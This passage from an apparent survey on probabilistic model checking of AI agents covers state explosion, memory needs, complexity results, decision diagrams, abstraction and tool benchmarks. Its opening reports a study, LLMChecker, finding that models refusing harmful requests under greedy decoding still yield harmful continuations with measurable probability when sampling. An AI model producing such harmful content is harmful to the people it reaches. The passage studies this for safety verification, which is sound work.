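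If two tokens were always enough to reach α = 0.99, each tree would keep at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the probability. But the tool drops all but the two most likely tokens even when their total probability is below 0.99, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that the 92% guarantee no longer holds in such cases. If the two tokens had a total probability of 0.9 at every step, the tree would keep only 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

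They tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every request when they always chose the most likely next token. Yet the computed probability of a harmful continuation ranged from 0.002 for one model to 0.211 for another. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a model might write when it chooses tokens at random, as deployed models often do.

The computed figure is a lower bound on the probability that the judge would label an eight-token continuation harmful. It only estimates how often complete answers are harmful, because the judge can make mistakes and later tokens can change whether an answer is harmful. To test the estimate, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different judge assess them. Prompts with a higher computed probability tended to produce harmful answers more often, with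 rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. These correlations are strong enough to help decide which prompts to test further, but too weak to show that a model stays below a given threshold.

Extending these trees from text to agents would require longer continuations and a way to estimate how likely each tool reply is. After an agent calls a tool, the next text comes from a website, a database or another program, so the language model's token probabilities don't give the probability of that reply.

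## How large a model each method can handle

The table lists the largest model each method handled in the experiments and what stopped it from going further. The sizes are only roughly comparable because time limits and machines varied widely. PrIC3's maximum is also a poor guide to which models it can handle, since it proved a threshold for a chain of 10¹² states but failed on a grid of about 1,000.

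| Method | Input | Proves or refutes | Relies on | Largest model | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | all states and transitions | refutes only | correct code | 26.6 million states | memory; may stop too early |
| Interval iteration | all states and transitions | both | correct code and rounding | 4.1 million states (a two-player game) | time, at 14.6 million |
| Partial exploration | a program that generates successors | both | correct code and rounding | 26.6 million states | models with no small core |
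| PrIC3 | a short program | both | an SMT solver, plus a conventional solver for refutations | 10¹² states | no simple formula for the bound |
| AdjointPDR | a short program | both, but a proof may never finish | the prototype's code | 10⁴ states; 8,670 with open choices | time and memory |
| Fixed point certificates | all states and transitions | both | a verified checker and an unverified translation | about 10⁷ states; about 10⁶ for the checker | time |
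| COOL-MC | a program and a network | both, for one policy | Storm | 27,856 states | time, on a whole Pokémon battle |
| Predicate abstraction | a program and a network | both, for one policy | an SMT solver | 8 blocks, 32 neurons per layer | queries about the network; false counterexamples |
| Shield with a risk budget | the safety-relevant part of an MDP | enforces a threshold | exact transition probabilities | over 100,000 states | needs a bound for every state |
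| Simulation | a simulator and a policy | both, with a chosen error rate | independent runs | almost 150 million states | rare failures and long runs |
| ProbGuard | recorded runs | neither; it estimates | the choice of symbols | a few yes-or-no conditions | too few runs |
| LLMChecker | token probabilities | refutes only | the labels given to texts | trees of eight tokens | the number of continuations |

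Every row also assumes that the input describes the real agent correctly.

### States multiply with variables

Volk and colleagues model a children's board game called Orchard, whose states are easy to count. Four trees have four pieces of fruit each, and a raven starts five steps away. Each round, the players roll a die that lands on one of the four fruits, a basket or the raven. They win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives.

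A state records how much fruit is left on each tree, where the raven is, and what the die shows. While the game is running, there are 624 combinations of fruit, five positions for the raven and seven possibilities for the die (six results, or not yet thrown), which makes 21,840 states. Another 629 states describe finished games, for a total of 22,469. With eight kinds of fruit tree instead of four, the same calculation gives about 21.9 million states, almost a thousand times as many.

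Each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Thirty such variables give about 10⁹ states and forty give about 10¹². A household robot's model that records whether each of 40 doors, lights and appliances is open or on therefore has about 10¹² states before it includes the robot's position.

The number of states grows even faster when states contain text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Twenty tokens make about one sentence, and a language-model agent's state may include many pages of conversation.

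### How much memory an explicit model needs

A program that stores only transitions with positive probability needs about 16 bytes for each, eight for the probability and eight for the number of the next state. Interval iteration adds two values of eight bytes per state. The Orchard model has two transitions per state on average, so a model like it takes about 48 bytes per state:

| States | Memory |
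|---|---|
| 22,469 (Orchard) | 1 MB |
| 10⁹ (30 yes-or-no variables) | 50 GB |
| 10¹² (40 yes-or-no variables) | 50 TB |

Models with more actions or more random outcomes need more memory. The estimate fits the PrIC3 experiments, where Storm had 8 GB and its explicit engine ran out of memory at 10⁹ states. On the double chain with 10⁷ states, the same engine ran out of time instead.

A full table of transition probabilities, including zeros, grows with the square of the number of states. *Inside madupite* (2025) describes a solver that spreads such tables across the computers in a cluster. Its test models have 100 actions, and any state can follow any other. The paper gives the table's size as 74 GiB for 1,000 states, but at eight bytes per number, that is the size for 10,000 states.

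The program also has to build the model before solving it, which means storing every state it finds. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, compared several programs on this task. One used at least 16 bytes per variable, or about 500 GB for 10⁹ states with 30 variables each. Others store a yes-or-no variable in a single bit, and would need about 4 GB if all 30 variables were yes-or-no.

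### What complexity theory says

For an explicit MDP, linear programming answers the threshold question in time polynomial in the number of states. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that value iteration can need exponentially many rounds. For example, on the Haddad–Monmege chain with n states in each arm, a typical run lasts about 2ⁿ steps.

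However, people rarely write down an MDP state by state. They write a short program, whose n variables may describe 2ⁿ states, so an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the number of states can take time exponential in the length of the program. For MDPs written this way, the threshold question is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be answered in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no algorithm can answer the threshold question in polynomial time for every such program. This holds without assuming P ≠ NP or anything else unproved.

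The proof uses a game in which the agent picks actions to reach a goal and its opponent, chance, determines the outcomes. If the agent has a strategy that wins against every outcome, it reaches the goal with probability 1. Otherwise, the probability is lower. Short programs can describe games in which finding the winner takes exponential time.

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which is somewhat easier to check. For a Markov chain written as a compact program, the threshold problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the program's length. All known algorithms still need exponential time in the worst case. The same holds for an MDP with λ = 0, the problem IC3 solves for hardware.

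These results apply to the hardest programs of a given length. A particular program can be easy to check, and most of the methods in the table are designed to exploit some feature that makes it easy.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

A policy for an MDP can use the complete state, but a robot may have no data on what is behind a door, and a language-model agent can use only the files it has opened. A partially observable MDP adds a set of observations and lets the policy depend only on the observations and actions so far. Volk and colleagues point out that verification then becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the threshold question correctly for every such model.

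In an ordinary MDP, at least one policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a bad state needs no memory, so only finitely many policies have to be considered. With partial observations, a policy may be able to raise that probability by using more of its history, and there is no general limit on how much history is useful.

If some policy exceeds λ, a program that tries longer and longer plans will still find a refutation eventually. The policy exceeds λ within a finite number of steps, and there are only finitely many ways to react to observations in that time. If the model is safe, the search may go on forever.

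To bound the probability under the worst policy, one can analyze the model as an ordinary MDP, in which the agent sees everything. Extra information cannot lower the maximum, so the bound also holds for an agent that sees less. Volk and colleagues tried a version of the game Orchard in which somebody secretly steals fruit before play begins. The highest probability of winning was 0.660 for players who couldn't see the theft and 0.666 for players who could. If winning were the bad event, the ordinary MDP would be enough to prove λ = 0.67, but proving λ = 0.66 would require the slower analysis with partial observations.

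This shortcut doesn't work for a shield, which relies on the lowest risk that the agent can achieve. Assuming full sight makes the estimate of that risk too low. For example, if a robot can avoid a hole only by seeing it, a shield that assumes perfect sight may let a nearly blind robot get too close.

### Why the number of states is a poor guide

The 10¹²-state chain that PrIC3 handled has only two variables, a counter and a failure flag, and a single rule, so you can work out its probability of failure on a pocket calculator. The result shows that PrIC3 can exploit this regularity, but not that it can handle 40 unrelated yes-or-no variables, which also give about 10¹² states.

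Models of agents are rarely this regular. A robot's risk in one room depends on that room's furniture, and each of a software agent's tools can fail in its own way. Some parts repeat, such as a retry counter or a battery that loses one unit per step, and a formula may cover those. But even a regular layout may not be enough, since PrIC3 failed on the grid.

End components can also affect running time more than the number of states does. Andriushchenko and colleagues timed PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for models with two opposing players, on 16 benchmarks. Its explicit engine took 50 seconds on a model with two million states, but 161 seconds on one with 30,002 states that was designed to have many end components. When that model was enlarged to 75,002 states, the engine reached the ten-minute limit.

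### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram stores a model as a kind of flow chart. Each node tests the value of one variable, and paths with the same remaining tests lead to the same node, which saves space. The diagram for the Orchard model represents all 22,469 states with 88 nodes and all 44,954 transitions with 946.

The difficulty comes during the calculation, because the probabilities of reaching a bad state also need a diagram, which stays small only if many states have equal values. In the chain, every value of the counter has a different probability of failure, so almost no part of that diagram can be shared. Storm's decision-diagram engine reached the time limit on the chain with 10¹² states. Regular models of modest size can also be slow to check. For the Zeroconf model with 10⁴ states, Batz and colleagues report about five minutes with decision diagrams and less than a tenth of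 a second with an explicit list.

Decision diagrams sometimes do much better on larger models. The table shows, in seconds, some of the times that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured on games. Each program had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and ten minutes. Tempest extends Storm to games.

| Model | States | PRISM-games, explicit | Tempest, explicit | PRISM-games, diagrams | PET, guaranteed bounds |
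|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManyMec | 75,002 | timeout | 98.6 | timeout | timeout |
| avoid | 1,436,404 | timeout | 12.9 | 240.8 | 57.5 |
| hallway_human | 2,025,000 | 50.1 | 101.3 | 4.0 | 39.6 |
| investors | 14,569,251 | out of memory | 171.2 | 62.8 | timeout |
| safe_nav | 17,052,941 | timeout | timeout | 110.8 | timeout |

Only decision diagrams solved the largest game, but they were almost 20 times slower than Tempest on "avoid". The fast results come from plain value iteration, which can stop before its answer is accurate. No program with guaranteed bounds solved either of the two largest games.

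Certifying a verdict would undo the saving, because the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues list every state.

### Merging states and skipping them

Bisimulation merges states whose future behaviour is the same. Two states can share a group if both are bad or neither is, and if each action in either state has a counterpart in the other with the same probability of leading to each group. The merged model gives exactly the same answer as the original. For Orchard, this removes 95% of the states, presumably because the four kinds of fruit are interchangeable. Having three apples and one pear left is equivalent to having one apple and three pears left.

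Small differences can break exact symmetry. If pears were slightly harder to pick than apples, those two situations would no longer be equivalent, even if the difference hardly affected the result. Predicate abstraction can still merge such states, but the resulting bound may be too high to be useful.

Partial exploration does not require such symmetry, and it visited only about a thousandth of the states on the protocol models. It may skip few states when every user sends the agent a different request, because many situations are then about equally likely.

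### Distilling the agent or its world into something smaller

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In verification, the small model can replace either the policy or the environment the policy acts in.

A decision tree can replace a neural network or a long table of actions. Volk and colleagues looked for a tree that represents a good way to play Orchard. Their first attempt needed 15 layers, partly because Storm's policy chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. They then added conditions such as "there are more apples left than any other fruit" and searched for any good policy that fits in a small tree. Within a minute, they found a policy that is roughly to pick whichever fruit is most plentiful.

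Both checkers and people can analyse such a tree far more easily than a network, but the result applies only to the tree. If a network controls the robot and the tree agrees with it in 99% of states, the remaining 1% may contain all the crashes. The guarantee applies to the robot only if the designer deploys the tree itself, which may perform worse than the network.

Replacing the world with a small model is harder. The model groups real situations into a manageable number of states and learns the transitions between them. If, for every real situation, the model's probability of moving to any set of groups is within ε of the true probability, then its probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is off by at most n · ε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the error can be as large as 0.1, so a computed risk of 0.02 proves only that the true risk is at most λ = 0.12. This argument gives no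 bound if the number of steps is unlimited.

Small errors in a model's probabilities can matter in practice. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die result in the game Orchard differ from the fair value of 1/6 by up to 1/36. The highest probability of winning then ranged from 0.432 to 0.796, compared with 0.631 for a fair die.

Estimating ε is itself difficult. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that exhaustively exploring explicit models is impractical for agents in open-ended environments, and that agents should learn compact, checkable models as they train. Delgrange adds that current error estimates are conservative and often assume that the agent keeps visiting the same situations or has already explored everything. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery robot has trained mostly in the main corridor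 of a warehouse, and its learned model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there.

Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates while the agent learns and refusing to certify routes with too little data. Delgrange also proposes having a language model write small PRISM programs for unfamiliar situations and a model checker test those programs. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, so it doesn't show how large an environment this approach could cover.

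### What current tools can do

The choice of algorithm hardly matters on a model the size of Orchard. Volk and colleagues report runtimes of 0.015 seconds for value iteration, 0.018 for optimistic value iteration and 0.24 for policy iteration.

The broadest test of building models was QComp 2023, a friendly competition that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe. Of its 229 initial benchmarks, 25 were unsupported by every program or took more than 30 minutes. Storm's explicit engine built 202 of the other 204 on a computer with 16 cores and 128 GB of memory. An experimental engine in another tool, Momba, used all the cores and was about nine times as fast as its single-core version. These results only cover building the models, so they don't show that Storm could also have checked a threshold on all 202.

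Tools have differed in the kinds of models they support as well as in speed. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) reports that Storm could handle 96 of the 100 problems in the 2019 competition, mcsta 86, EPMC 63 and PRISM 58. By 2023, the organisers had moved on to harder problems, such as games and partially observable models, for which many tools were still prototypes. The partially observable category had only three benchmarks.

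More recent competitions offer little evidence about size. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers stochastic models, including ones with continuous variables. It introduces three new tools and a set of simplified benchmarks, because researchers could not previously compare some of the tools directly. A year later, no tool in that category took part in the repeatability check, according to Holzinger and Ladner's *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*. Most of the sizes in the first table therefore come from the methods' developers.

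Value iteration runs faster on hardware that can update many states at once. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) presents MOPMC, which checks several objectives and runs these updates on a graphics processor. It was generally faster than Storm and PRISM on larger models. The speedup is limited because the graph searches before the updates can take longer than the updates themselves.

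Adding memory also helps only a little. A cluster with a thousand times the memory of a single computer can store a thousand times as many states, which is enough for only about ten more yes-or-no variables.
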